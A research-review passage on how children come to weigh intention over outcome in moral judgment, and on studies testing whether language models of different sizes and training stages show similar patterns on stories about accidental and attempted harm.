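An observer can excuse some accidents without considering what the person believed. If someone trips and breaks a vase, the observer can excuse them simply because they didn't act intentionally. But someone who throws away a vase believing it to be rubbish did act intentionally. To excuse them, the observer has to work out from the false belief that they didn't mean to destroy anything valuable.

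Proft and Rakoczy (2019), in *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, compared accidents caused by clumsiness with accidents caused by a false belief. They tested 70 five-year-olds, 70 seven-year-olds and 48 adults. In one story, blue fertilizer kills Grandma's flowers. Lisa pours it on deliberately, Kathrin trips and knocks it off the shelf, and Maja pours it from a yellow box that she thinks holds the right kind. Each participant judged Lisa and one of the other two, answering questions about wrongness, meanness and punishment. The researchers added up the answers for each girl and subtracted the other girl's total from Lisa's, giving a difference that could range from −9 to 9.

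Children distinguished Lisa from the clumsy girl more clearly than from the mistaken one. The kind of accident explained about 12% of the variation in children's scores that other factors did not explain, but less than 1% in adults. For all false-belief accidents, including harmless breaches of a rule, the five-year-olds' average difference was only 0.67 points, which could be due to chance.

Two further experiments looked for the missing step. In the first, 32 five-year-olds said whether each character had caused the harm intentionally. They answered yes about 66% of the time for deliberate harm and 33% of the time for harm based on a false belief, so they could infer from a false belief that the harm was unintended, though not reliably. In the second, with 74 five-year-olds, some children answered this question just before judging, and the experimenter corrected any mistakes. Their judgments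 distinguished the mistaken girl from Lisa more clearly than those of children who went straight to the judgment (r = 0.36), and about as clearly as another group's judgments distinguished the clumsy girl from Lisa.

Proft and Rakoczy conclude that five-year-olds have the necessary concepts but struggle, unprompted, to combine the two steps of working out that someone didn't know and excusing her for that reason. The experiment supports their ability to take the second step better than the first, because the experimenter supplied the answer to any child who missed it. It shows that five-year-olds accept "she didn't know" as an excuse once they have heard it, but not how many would have worked out for themselves that she didn't know.

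A reader can condemn some attempts from the stated aim alone, as when a girl in a story wants to hurt her brother but misses. Judging other attempts requires understanding what the character believes, as in the story of Grace, who mistakes sugar for poison. A link between false-belief scores and blame should therefore be strongest for harm done in ignorance and for attempts that fail because of a mistake. It should be weak for clumsy accidents and for attempts that can be judged by the stated aim alone.

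Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, build on the two-process model, in which accidents create a conflict but failed attempts do not. They propose that resolving this conflict takes self-control, because observers must hold back their negative reaction to whoever caused the harm. Their model predicts that children will condemn failed attempts at about five and learn to excuse accidents later, as their self-control improves. This fits the order in the Boston data.

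In a 2013 experiment, adults who were kept busy with a demanding task could still tell whether a character had meant to cause harm, but they stopped excusing characters who had caused it by accident. So even adults can know a person's intention without letting it affect their verdict.

### What training shows about causes

Gvozdic and colleagues tried to change children's judgments instead of only measuring correlations. At a science museum in Paris, five- to eight-year-olds watched wordless cartoons in which a figure on a swing hit a passer-by on purpose, hit him by accident, or stopped before the passer-by fell over by himself. Each child then received one of three kinds of training and watched the cartoons again.

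All three groups heard a story about a boy who trips while throwing a ball, which hits his friend on the head. The control group was told that people answer differently depending on whether they focus on the injury or on what the boy wanted. The second group was also told repeatedly to consider what he wanted. The third group received those instructions plus warnings about the "trap" of looking only at the injury, and the experimenter put a picture of a cage over the picture of the hurt child.

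Only the children who heard the warnings changed how they weighed intention against causing harm (p = 0.01). Afterwards, their answers no longer differed reliably from adults' answers. Telling children to think about intentions made no detectable difference by itself, which suggests that they already noticed intentions but had trouble setting the injury aside.

The evidence is weaker than the random assignment makes it look. The researchers excluded children who couldn't explain the lesson after one repetition, which removed 2 from the control group, 12 from the intention group and 15 from the group that heard the warnings. Each group ended up with 24 children, but the two harder lessons had filtered out more of those who struggled, so the children who remained in those groups may have had better language or self-control. The training story was also very similar to the cartoons, and the second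 test followed immediately, so some children may simply have learned the approved answer.

Gvozdic and colleagues argue that theory of mind is necessary but not sufficient for mature judgment. Their result supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but they did not test whether it is necessary, because they neither measured false-belief understanding nor taught it to children who lacked it. A direct test would be to train children who fail false-belief tasks until they pass, then check whether they excuse accidents more often than untrained children of the same age. Proft and Rakoczy came closer to this by supplying the content of a particular belief, but they did not establish whether improving children's general understanding of beliefs would change how they assign blame.

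### Does theory of mind drive the shift?

Age is the most obvious alternative explanation, since older children do better on both kinds of task. The second study by Ochoa and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that age explains the whole link. The four-year-olds who passed the belief questions made more use of intention than the children who failed, even though they were younger on average (53.6 months compared with 57.8).

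Language ability is harder to rule out, because children have to follow a story to answer either kind of question. But in the first study by Ochoa and colleagues, the children who failed the belief questions still judged sensibly in true-belief stories of similar length. A general difficulty following stories would have affected those judgments too. False-belief stories may still require more language skill, so this control is only partial.

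The most serious alternative explanation is that executive function, which includes self-control, could produce a correlation between false-belief understanding and excusing accidents even if neither affected the other. *All for One* cites a meta-analysis in which executive function in the preschool years predicted later false-belief understanding, and the Paris training suggests that self-control also matters for excusing accidents.

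Studies that measured executive function still found a link between theory of mind and moral judgment. Baez, Herrera and colleagues (2018), in *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents*, tested 57 boys, 35 of whom had grown up in institutional care. With executive function and upbringing held constant, a boy who scored one standard deviation higher on theory of mind rated accidental harm 0.41 standard deviations more permissible and gave it 0.46 standard deviations less punishment. However, the theory-of-mind test had boys read mental states from pictures of eyes, so these figures are not direct evidence about false-belief understanding. *The relationship between preschoolers' understanding* reports a similarly robust link in four- to six-year-olds, but with how nice they thought considerate people were rather than with blame.

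Influence may also run from moral judgment to belief tracking. In the second study by Ochoa and colleagues, children identified a character's false belief 75% of the time when the character meant well but only 53% when the character meant harm. Tsoi (2019), in *False belief understanding for mean versus nice interactions in children and adults*, found the opposite tendency, with three- to five-year-olds understanding false beliefs better in mean interactions than in nice ones. In both studies, the moral content of a story affected how well children tracked beliefs. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* reports that Smetana and colleagues followed preschoolers over time and found both positive and negative effects of theory of mind on later moral judgments.

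Children's judgments about punishment fit least well with the claim that theory of mind alone drives the shift. Deciding whether Bobby is mean and deciding whether he deserves a time-out require the same knowledge of his mind, yet children who had that knowledge used it only for the first decision. Cushman and colleagues found a similar gap between judgments of naughtiness and punishment, and interpreted it as a sign that moral concepts themselves change. Killen and colleagues did find a link between false-belief understanding and punishment judgments, but they asked how acceptable it was to punish, and Ochoa and colleagues note that the different question formats and ages make the results hard to compare.

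Whether children need false-belief understanding to judge by intention depends on how researchers measure the two abilities. The toddlers Woo tested preferred well-meaning agents with false beliefs, although children can't pass a spoken false-belief task until much later. If that result holds up, passing such a task can't be a precondition for every evaluation based on intention, but it may still be one for spoken verdicts about people who cause harm in ignorance. Those verdicts are the relevant comparison for a language model, and the evidence favours belief understanding as one of several requirements for them.

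### The association to look for in models

If a model must identify a character's false belief before it can excuse an accident, answers that get the belief wrong should rarely excuse the character, while answers that get it right may or may not. Suppose a model gets the belief wrong in 50 stories and never excuses the character, and gets it right in another 50 and excuses the character in 25. The correlation is only 0.58, although every story fits the requirement. Because a strict requirement can produce a modest correlation, researchers need to report all four combinations of right or wrong belief and harsh or lenient verdict.

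The children's results give odds ratios between 4 and 472, which are too imprecise to serve as a target effect size for language models. The figures from Baez and colleagues correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.45, which is more usable, though it comes from adolescents and a different test. A study would need about 47 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. With 12 models the chance is about one in four, and models from one family are not independent, so a null result from a dozen of them would be only weak evidence against a correlation.

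Comparing answers within a model avoids part of this problem. Ochoa and colleagues tested belief and judgment in the same story, and a study of models can do the same with hundreds of stories, each paired with a true-belief version. If models resemble four- and five-year-olds, correct answers about the character's belief should be associated with a large difference in how they rate the character's intention, but little or no difference in how much punishment they assign.

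## Comparisons of smaller and larger models on causal and moral stories

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared smaller and larger language models on stories that psychologists had written for experiments on people. They took 144 stories about causation from 20 papers and 62 moral stories from four others, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people in the US and UK.

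In one causal story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on, which he isn't allowed to do, and the horse breaks under their weight. The question is whether Billy caused it to break, and people tend to say yes because he was the one who broke a rule. The moral stories are dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by harming others, and the question is whether doing so is morally permissible.

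To compare models with people, the researchers sorted the stories into three groups. A story counted as a "yes" if more than 60% of people answered yes, as a "no" if fewer than 40% did, and as ambiguous otherwise. They sorted each model's answers the same way, using the probability it gave to "yes" relative to "no". Agreement is the percentage of stories for which the model's answer and the people's answers fell in the same group.

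The agreement score is hard to interpret because people were divided on 29 of the 62 moral stories. A program that gave every story a 50% chance of "yes" would agree with people on 47% of the moral stories, more than any of the models did. The program's intent weight and outcome weight would both be zero, so a high agreement score doesn't require sensitivity to intentions.

### What changed with size

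The table shows agreement for four OpenAI models, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column uses only the 33 moral stories on which people mostly agreed. It gives the chance that a story people accepted gets a higher probability of "yes" than one they rejected, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | Causal agreement (%) | Moral agreement (%) | Moral ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT3-curie-v1 | 36.8 ± 6.2 | 26.6 ± 8.1 | 0.45 |
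| GPT3.5-davinci-v2 | 37.8 ± 5.6 | 32.3 ± 8.1 | 0.67 |
| GPT3.5-davinci-v3 | 41.3 ± 5.6 | 20.2 ± 7.3 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 43.1 ± 5.9 | 41.9 ± 8.9 | 0.74 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that larger models agree with people more, citing curie and davinci as the clearest example. But davinci-v2 beats curie by only 1 point on the causal stories and about 6 on the moral ones, both well within the margin of error. The improvement looks bigger in the ranking scores, although with so few stories each score could be off by about 0.2 in either direction.

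The two models also differ in more than size. The text describes a comparison between curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, and the original davinci, which had 175 billion and the same training setup. However, the tables report results for davinci-v2 instead of the original davinci. According to the appendix, OpenAI tuned both curie and davinci-v2 on answers written by people, but davinci-v2 started from a different model, code-davinci-002. Its higher scores could come from that starting point instead of its size.

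The gap between curie and GPT-4 is larger but even harder to interpret. GPT-4 was available only as a chat model, without access to its probabilities, so the researchers recorded one answer per story and counted "not sure" as 50%. They warn against comparing results across the two methods.

The two davinci models are a more controlled comparison, because OpenAI produced v3 from v2 by further training with human feedback. From v2 to v3, agreement rose by 3.5 points on the causal stories and fell by 12 on the moral ones. The intervals for the moral stories overlap, but the fall is slightly more than two standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent, so it may be real. The ranking score fell only from 0.67 to 0.61, while the average error of the probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.51. The most likely explanation is that v3 became more certain of its answers, which reduces agreement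 on stories that divide people, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that v3 judged the stories less well.

The agreement score can be misleading. In an experiment with prompts, an automatic search found that agreement on the moral stories rose from 32.3% to 40.4% when the prompt described the person answering as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results. But the model became worse at telling acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, with its ranking score falling from 0.67 to 0.46, about the level of guessing.

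### Awareness and side effects

Nie and colleagues also estimated a weight for each of several factors, because overall agreement can't show which features of a story affect a model's answers. One factor in the causal stories is whether the person knows they are breaking a rule or doing something unusual. Its weight is the average probability of "yes" over the stories in which the person knows this, minus the average over the stories in which they don't.

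The intent weight compares versions of one story that differ only in intention. The factor weights look similar, but they compare different stories, which also differ in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that their selection of stories may have biased the estimates.

Awareness is the factor closest to false belief, since a person who causes harm through a false belief is unaware of what they are doing. The paper shows the weights for awareness only in charts and doesn't discuss them. The question in these stories is also whether the person caused the outcome, which is different from whether they deserve blame.

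The moral factor closest to intention is whether the harm is a means to the person's goal or a side effect of pursuing it. People generally find harm more permissible when it is a side effect. No model, large or small, showed a clear preference like this. Neither kind of harm is accidental, because a person who diverts a trolley knows that it will hit someone.

A further test measured whether models could recognise these factors when given a short passage and a few examples. Davinci-v2 correctly identified whether the person was aware 97% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. On means and side effects it scored 58%, slightly below the 63% that the same strategy would have scored. The results for curie are unusable because its awareness score is 97% in one table and 47% in another, though both should report the same measure. Recognising awareness in a passage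 is easier than taking it into account in a judgment, which five-year-olds often fail to do.

Small models often misunderstood the stories. The researchers asked curie to explain its answers to ten causal stories it had got wrong, and eight of the explanations contradicted the facts of the story. GPT-4's explanations of its own ten errors contained no such mistakes. In the Boston experiment, Cushman and colleagues dropped answers from children who had misunderstood the story. Researchers comparing model sizes may mistake poor reading for immature judgment unless they also drop answers from models that misunderstood the story.

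Larger models didn't resemble people more in every respect. Two of the smallest models, like people, found acts more permissible when the person acting benefited, but most of the larger ones didn't. If similarity to adults were a sign of maturity, those two would count as more mature on this factor than most of the larger models.

### How strongly outcomes affect chat models

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring how much weight models give to outcomes. They repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b, in most cases generating 100 answers from each model. Two experiments changed only the outcome of a risky act.

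In the first of these, participants estimated how likely a bad outcome was and learned whether it had happened. They then estimated the probability again and rated how reckless and negligent the person in the story had been and how much blame and punishment that person deserved. Each participant saw only one outcome. The researchers measured the effect of the outcome with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Among people, the largest effect was 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro gave only 28 valid answers, and outcomes reliably affected only its probability estimates.

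Part of this exaggeration comes from the way d is calculated. The models' answers varied about half as much as people's on average. A hundred answers from one model vary less than answers from a hundred people because they all come from the same system. Halving the spread doubles d even if the averages stay the same, which would turn an effect of 0.83 into about 1.7. That is still far below the largest effects in the models.

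When the second experiment showed both outcomes to the same participant, all of people's judgments became much less sensitive to the outcome, and only blame and punishment still showed more than a small effect. GPT-4 no longer rated the person as more reckless or negligent when the result was bad, but it still assigned more blame and punishment, which is the moral-luck pattern found in adults. In contrast, the outcome's effect on Claude 2.1's blame ratings grew from 4.47 to 6.37, and most of Llama 2's effects grew too. A model can therefore look more or less outcome-based depending on whether it is shown one outcome or both, much as children in Boston answered differently after hearing a second story.

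Neither experiment varied the person's intention, so these large effects don't show whether the models weighed outcomes more heavily than intentions, as young children do. A model that responds strongly to outcomes may respond even more strongly to intentions.

Another experiment suggests that models also infer intentions from outcomes. In its story, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care that it will also affect the environment. When the effect was harmful, 82% of people said he caused it intentionally, compared with 23% when it was helpful. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harmful effect intentional in every answer and the helpful effect intentional in none. If a blame story leaves the intention unclear, a model might likewise treat a bad result as deliberate, and its verdict would then look as if it were based on the outcome.

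Almeida and colleagues tested only one model from each company, so their results can't show whether these tendencies grow or shrink with size.

### Size and life-and-death choices

Later studies compared many more models, but mostly on dilemmas about whom to save. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The distance between a model's choices and people's was proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times larger. The relationship held after Takemoto controlled for model family, and size alone explained about half of the variation.

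This is much stronger evidence for an effect of size than the difference between curie and davinci. But nobody in these dilemmas holds a false belief or means any harm, and the choices differ only in who dies, so a model could match people's choices perfectly and still condemn anyone who causes harm by accident.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) compared larger and smaller members of the Mistral, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 families on similar dilemmas. The smaller models tended to justify their choices more by consequences and less by duties or rules.

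Choosing to save five people because five is more than one is very different from calling John naughtier because he broke more cups, so this result only resembles the outcome-to-intent shift within a family. The number of people saved is a reason for an action not yet taken, and a thoughtful adult might well give it, whereas calling John naughtier is a verdict on someone who has already caused harm. The study also found no reliable correlation across models between the tendency to reason from the number saved and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.23, p = 0.22), so the tendency doesn't simply fade as models become more capable.

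*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) likewise found that larger models resembled ordinary people more. Smaller models gave extreme support to impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally. This difference is about how widely to extend concern for others and does not involve people's intentions.

### Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's work into a six-stage scale that grades the reasons a person gives for a moral decision. Reasons at stages 1 and 2 appeal to punishment and self-interest, stages 3 and 4 to other people's expectations and to rules, and stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as universal rights. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and used another language model to assign a stage to each answer.

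Of the models' answers, 86% were placed at stages 5 and 6, compared with an estimate of only about 20% for people's answers. Another 10% were at stage 4, compared with about half of people's. The average for each model ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17.

The scores are too high to reveal a developmental sequence. Larger models might have passed through the lower stages earlier in training or skipped them entirely, and the finished models would look the same either way. Finding an order would require models that sometimes give low-stage reasons, such as much smaller ones or base models. All 13 models had received training beyond the base stage, which may have taught them to talk about rights and principles.

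Kasat and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between model size and average stage. With only 13 models, that falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance, although the paper gives p < 0.05. The paper also lists no parameter count for six of the 13 models. For the other seven, the correlation is 0.64, but chance could easily produce that with so few models. Differences in training also make the effect of size hard to isolate, since the highest-scoring model is the largest with a listed size and was also trained specifically for reasoning.

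The stages also measure something different from the outcome-to-intent shift. A model could appeal to universal justice while demanding punishment for an accident, and the grader might still assign stage 6. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and include it in their evidence for "moral ventriloquism", the hypothesis that preference training teaches models the language of mature reasoning without the development behind it. They acknowledge a circularity, because preference training may reward the same language that defines Kohlberg's highest stages. The grading models had also received such training.

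*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to place their own reasoning on Kohlberg's scale and treated the answers as self-description. A high placement may show only that a model is fluent in the language of rights and principles.

### Test batteries based on Piaget

Tests of general cognitive development separate small models from large ones, but Kohlberg's dilemmas do not. *CogLM* has 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities from Piaget's theory. Scores rose with size in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and in Llama-2-chat from 7 to 70 billion.

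The ten abilities do not include moral judgment or false-belief understanding. The closest is empathy, tested with questions such as which birthday present to give a cousin who likes outdoor sports when you prefer video games. After a correction for guessing, the largest OPT model scored −3 on these questions, slightly worse than chance. Llama-2-chat-70B scored 66, and adults scored 84.

The order in which abilities appeared only loosely matches the order in which children acquire them. The largest OPT model scored 64 on one of the earliest abilities, understanding what familiar things are like, such as the colour of snow. But it scored −4 on another early ability, knowing that a ball is still there when a cloth covers it. It scored higher than −4 on several abilities that children acquire years later, including working backwards from a result (20) and planning (14).

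*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the reverse of the childhood order in 230 models that can process images as well as text. On 1,503 questions, the models did worse on abilities that develop early in children than on those that develop later, and the early abilities improved less with model size or didn't improve at all. The researchers also altered images so that the correct answer changed, and concluded that larger models were relying more on shortcuts instead of getting closer to real understanding.

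The order a test finds also depends on how it classifies abilities. Li and colleagues place intentionality, which they define as seeing what others want, in Piaget's last stage. But preschoolers use intentions in their moral judgments, and infants may too. If intentionality were classified as an early ability, a strong score on it would be evidence against the reversed order, not for it.

*Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) included moral tasks, one of which tested whether a model offers help only when someone has caused a result by accident. Google's LaMDA scored higher on social and moral understanding (4.33) than on theory of mind (2.86). One would expect the reverse if belief tracking came first, but the two sets of tasks may not be equally hard. The study also tested only one model, so it can't show an order of development.

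### What else changes with size

Model size would be an imperfect substitute for age even if the stories were perfect. Developers may train a small model on a larger one's answers, as they did with Alpaca-7B, which Nie and colleagues tested. Such a model can learn mature-sounding judgments that it would not have learned from ordinary text at its size. Comparing it with larger models would then underestimate the effect of size.

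The experiments that Nie and colleagues drew on appeared between 1976 and 2021, so their stories and results may be in the training data. If larger models remember more of this material, they could give the typical adult answer without working it out. Testing with new stories would reduce this risk. Small models may fail because they can't follow the answer format, which would make their judgments look less mature than they are.

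Most model families come in only a few sizes. If size had no effect, three models would line up in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and four models one time in 24. Adding more stories makes each model's score more precise but doesn't add sizes. A convincing result would need to recur in several families, with the same training data and tuning across the models within each family.

### The comparison that is missing

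No published study appears to have tested how judgments of accidental and attempted harm change with size within a single model family, or to have run such a test on the frontier models of late 2026. The existing comparisons of size would not show whether the intent share rises, falls or stays the same as models grow.

The closest test of current models is *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, October 2026), which gave 11 models scenarios that cross good and bad decisions with good and bad results, much as Grace's four stories cross intention with outcome. In each scenario, an agent chooses the more or the less reliable of two tools, then succeeds or fails by chance. A model writes a lesson from what happened. A fresh session of the same model reads the lesson, along with each tool's full reliability record, and chooses a tool for the next run.

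When the better tool had failed by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. An unlucky result could count against a sound decision even when the model had evidence that the decision was sound. The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent of one another. The lesson made almost no difference when the worse tool had succeeded by luck.

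These models were choosing a tool for themselves, and nobody in the scenarios intended or suffered harm. A model could handle luck well in these scenarios and still judge Grace by whether her friend died. The effect was clear in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the other five, three Claude models from Anthropic and two GPT-6 models from OpenAI, it stayed below the threshold Nakayashiki had set in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of these models, so the results can't show whether size made the difference.

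## Comparisons of the same model before and after instruction tuning

A base model and its tuned version make a cleaner comparison than two models of different sizes, because they have the same architecture, number of parameters and pretraining. If the two judge Grace differently, the later training caused the difference. But that training usually combines instruction tuning with preference training, so the comparison can't show which part mattered.

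Tuning could change the ratings in several ways. A base model may already represent what a character wants and believes but make little use of this information when judging, and tuning may teach it to use the information more. Tuning may also teach a general aversion to harm. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, argues that safety training can make this aversion strong enough to override principles stated in the prompt, but its experiments varied the instructions given to ten models, not their training. Or tuning may only teach the model to use more of the rating scale.

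The table shows the consequences for a hypothetical base model whose blame ratings cluster around the middle of a scale from 0 to 100. Harm aversion has two rows because a model could react only to actual harm, or to any story in which someone causes or attempts harm.

| | Neutral | Attempted | Accidental | Intentional | Intent weight | Outcome weight | Intent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
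| Base model | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Tuned to use mental states | 25 | 60 | 35 | 70 | 35 | 10 | 0.78 |
| Tuned against harm that happens | 40 | 45 | 80 | 85 | 5 | 40 | 0.11 |
| Tuned against any harm in the story | 40 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 20 | 25 | 0.44 |
| Tuned to use more of the scale | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |

If instruction tuning teaches a model to use mental states, the model judges attempted harm more harshly and accidental harm more leniently than it did before. If tuning instead makes the model more averse to harm that actually occurs, it judges accidents more harshly but not attempts, and intent accounts for a smaller share of its judgments.

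Aversion to any harm in the story is the most misleading case. It adds 30 points to every rating except the neutral one, which raises the share from 0.33 to 0.44 even though the model is no better at telling a bad intention from a harmless one. Adding the same amount to those three ratings always moves the share toward 0.5, because the gap between attempts and accidents stays the same while the gap between intentional and neutral acts grows.

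Using more of the scale multiplies both weights by four but doesn't change the share or which of two stories gets the higher rating. The strongest evidence would therefore be a reversal, in which the base model rates accidents as worse than attempts and the tuned model does the opposite. Among these examples, only the use of mental states produces a reversal. A fall in the accident rating would be weaker evidence, because stretching the scale lowers any rating that starts below the middle.

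### The Knobe effect before and after tuning

The most detailed comparison of base and tuned models on intention concerns the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one, as in the story of the company chairman. The philosopher Joshua Knobe reported it in 2003 after questioning people in a Manhattan park. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates classic experiments for AI agents, he also gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers, and 77% called the harmful effect intentional, compared with 30% for the helpful one.

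Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave 80 such scenarios to base and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Half of the scenarios have a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. In one harmful scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. They sampled 283 answers per scenario from each model and subtracted the average rating for helpful effects from the average for harmful ones.

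| | Base: harmful | Base: helpful | Base: difference | Tuned: harmful | Tuned: helpful | Tuned: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
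| Gemma-2-27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

For comparison, 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios in an earlier study. Their ratings averaged 7.62 for harmful effects and 4.47 for helpful ones, a difference of 3.15.

The effect was larger after tuning in all six pairs. Model size made less difference than tuning. Among the tuned models, the effect grew with size in the Gemma models but was about equal in the two Llama models. In five of the six pairs, tuning also raised the ratings for helpful effects, so those models rated foreseen effects of both kinds as more intentional after tuning, with a larger increase for harmful ones.

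Raimondi and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for their main comparisons, but they calculated these much as if repeated answers from one model came from different people. The agreement across six model pairs in three families is better evidence. All of the results come from one prompt wording, which the researchers deliberately kept fixed, and there appears to be no replication with other prompts.

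The base models' ratings may also reveal little about what those models inferred, because their answers may have been close to random, and random answers can't show a Knobe effect or any other pattern. If a program picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, its average over 40 stories would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages of the base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters varied by about 0.6, though the researchers also changed the sampling settings between runs, which could account for some of the variation. The study reports no ratings for questions with obvious answers, which would have helped to show whether the models were answering at random.

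### Swapping one layer

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for where in the network the effect arises. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, its activations, to the next. The researchers ran the base and tuned versions on the same scenario. For each layer in turn, they replaced the tuned model's activations after that layer with the base model's and let the tuned model finish. At the layer where the swap reduced the effect most, it fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

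They conclude that tuning creates the bias and that the bias sits in a few middle-to-late layers. The experiment supports a weaker claim. A swap after layer 15 also discards whatever the tuned model computed in earlier layers, so tuning's contribution has to pass through that point but may have arisen anywhere before it. A model that gave every scenario the same rating would also produce a difference of exactly zero, and the paper reports only the difference after swapping, not the ratings used to calculate it.

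The swap left most scores on general tests close to where they were, except in Mistral. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, most of the way back to the base model's 42.6%. Its scores on two of the other three tests also moved most of the way back to the base model's. So the swap seems to have undone tuning more generally, at least in Mistral.

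### From a bad result to an inferred intention

The outcome weight concerns blame, whereas the Knobe effect concerns how much a bad result increases the intention people attribute to the person responsible. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this "backwards inference": an outcome changes what people think was in the agent's mind, which changes their moral judgment. An outcome can also affect a verdict directly, as in the case of the two nannies.

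A simple model shows how the two paths combine. Let *k* be the amount by which a bad result raises perceived intention, *a* the blame added by each point of perceived intention, and *b* the blame that the result adds directly. Then

outcome weight = *b* + *a* × *k*.

If *k* is 2, *a* is 5 and *b* is zero, the outcome weight is 10, even though the outcome has no direct effect on blame. Tuning that doubled *a* would make the model weigh intention twice as heavily, but it would also double the outcome weight to 20. The intent share would not change, because the intent weight would double too. Researchers therefore need to ask the model what the character intended as well as how much blame the character deserves. Grace's stories leave less room than many others for inferring intention from the outcome, because they state what she believes.

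Nobody in the Knobe scenarios is mistaken about what their action will do (Bill knows what his gadget will do), and nobody tries to cause harm and fails. A model could therefore show a large Knobe effect and still forgive Grace for the accident. Adults also show the effect strongly, so its growth isn't a move toward childish judgment. Tuning brought five of the six models closer to the human difference of 3.15, and the largest Gemma overshot it.

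Tuned models sometimes infer less malice than people do. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the tuned Gemma 4 12B a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. On a six-point scale, the model rated the doctor's wish to harm or embarrass the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated this motive lower than people did when the doctor reported the fraud.

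In a similar story with an open question, 8.5 to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned such a motive, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the character a grudge, 55 to 93% of Gemma's answers mentioned one. So a tuned model could err in either direction when an accident story leaves the intention open, depending on what else the story contains.

### When a base model barely uses the scale

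Wu and Shi preregistered a comparison of the tuned Gemma with its base version, but it failed because of how the base model used the rating scale. To calibrate the ratings, they had written short texts about 70 everyday events, each in four versions that stated different motives. A motive should get a high rating in texts that state it and a low rating in texts that state its opposite. The average ratings for these two kinds of text were 2.32 to 2.71 points apart in the tuned model but only 0.45 to 0.50 apart in the base model, and Wu and Shi called the comparison uninformative.

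An error of 0.1 points is about 4% of the distance between the two averages in the tuned model but about 21% in the base model. If the base model appears to attribute more or less malice than the tuned model, the difference may therefore be an error enlarged by rescaling. Wu and Shi required a distance of at least 0.3 points. The base model met this minimum, but its results were still too imprecise to be useful.

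Flat ratings make the intent share for Grace's stories imprecise in the same way. Suppose the attempted and accidental ratings each have a standard error of 0.1. The share then has a standard error of about 0.03 if the intentional and neutral ratings are 2.5 points apart, and about 0.14 if they are 0.5 points apart, even before counting errors in those two ratings. A change in the share from 0.4 to 0.6 could easily be chance in the second case, but would be clear in the first.

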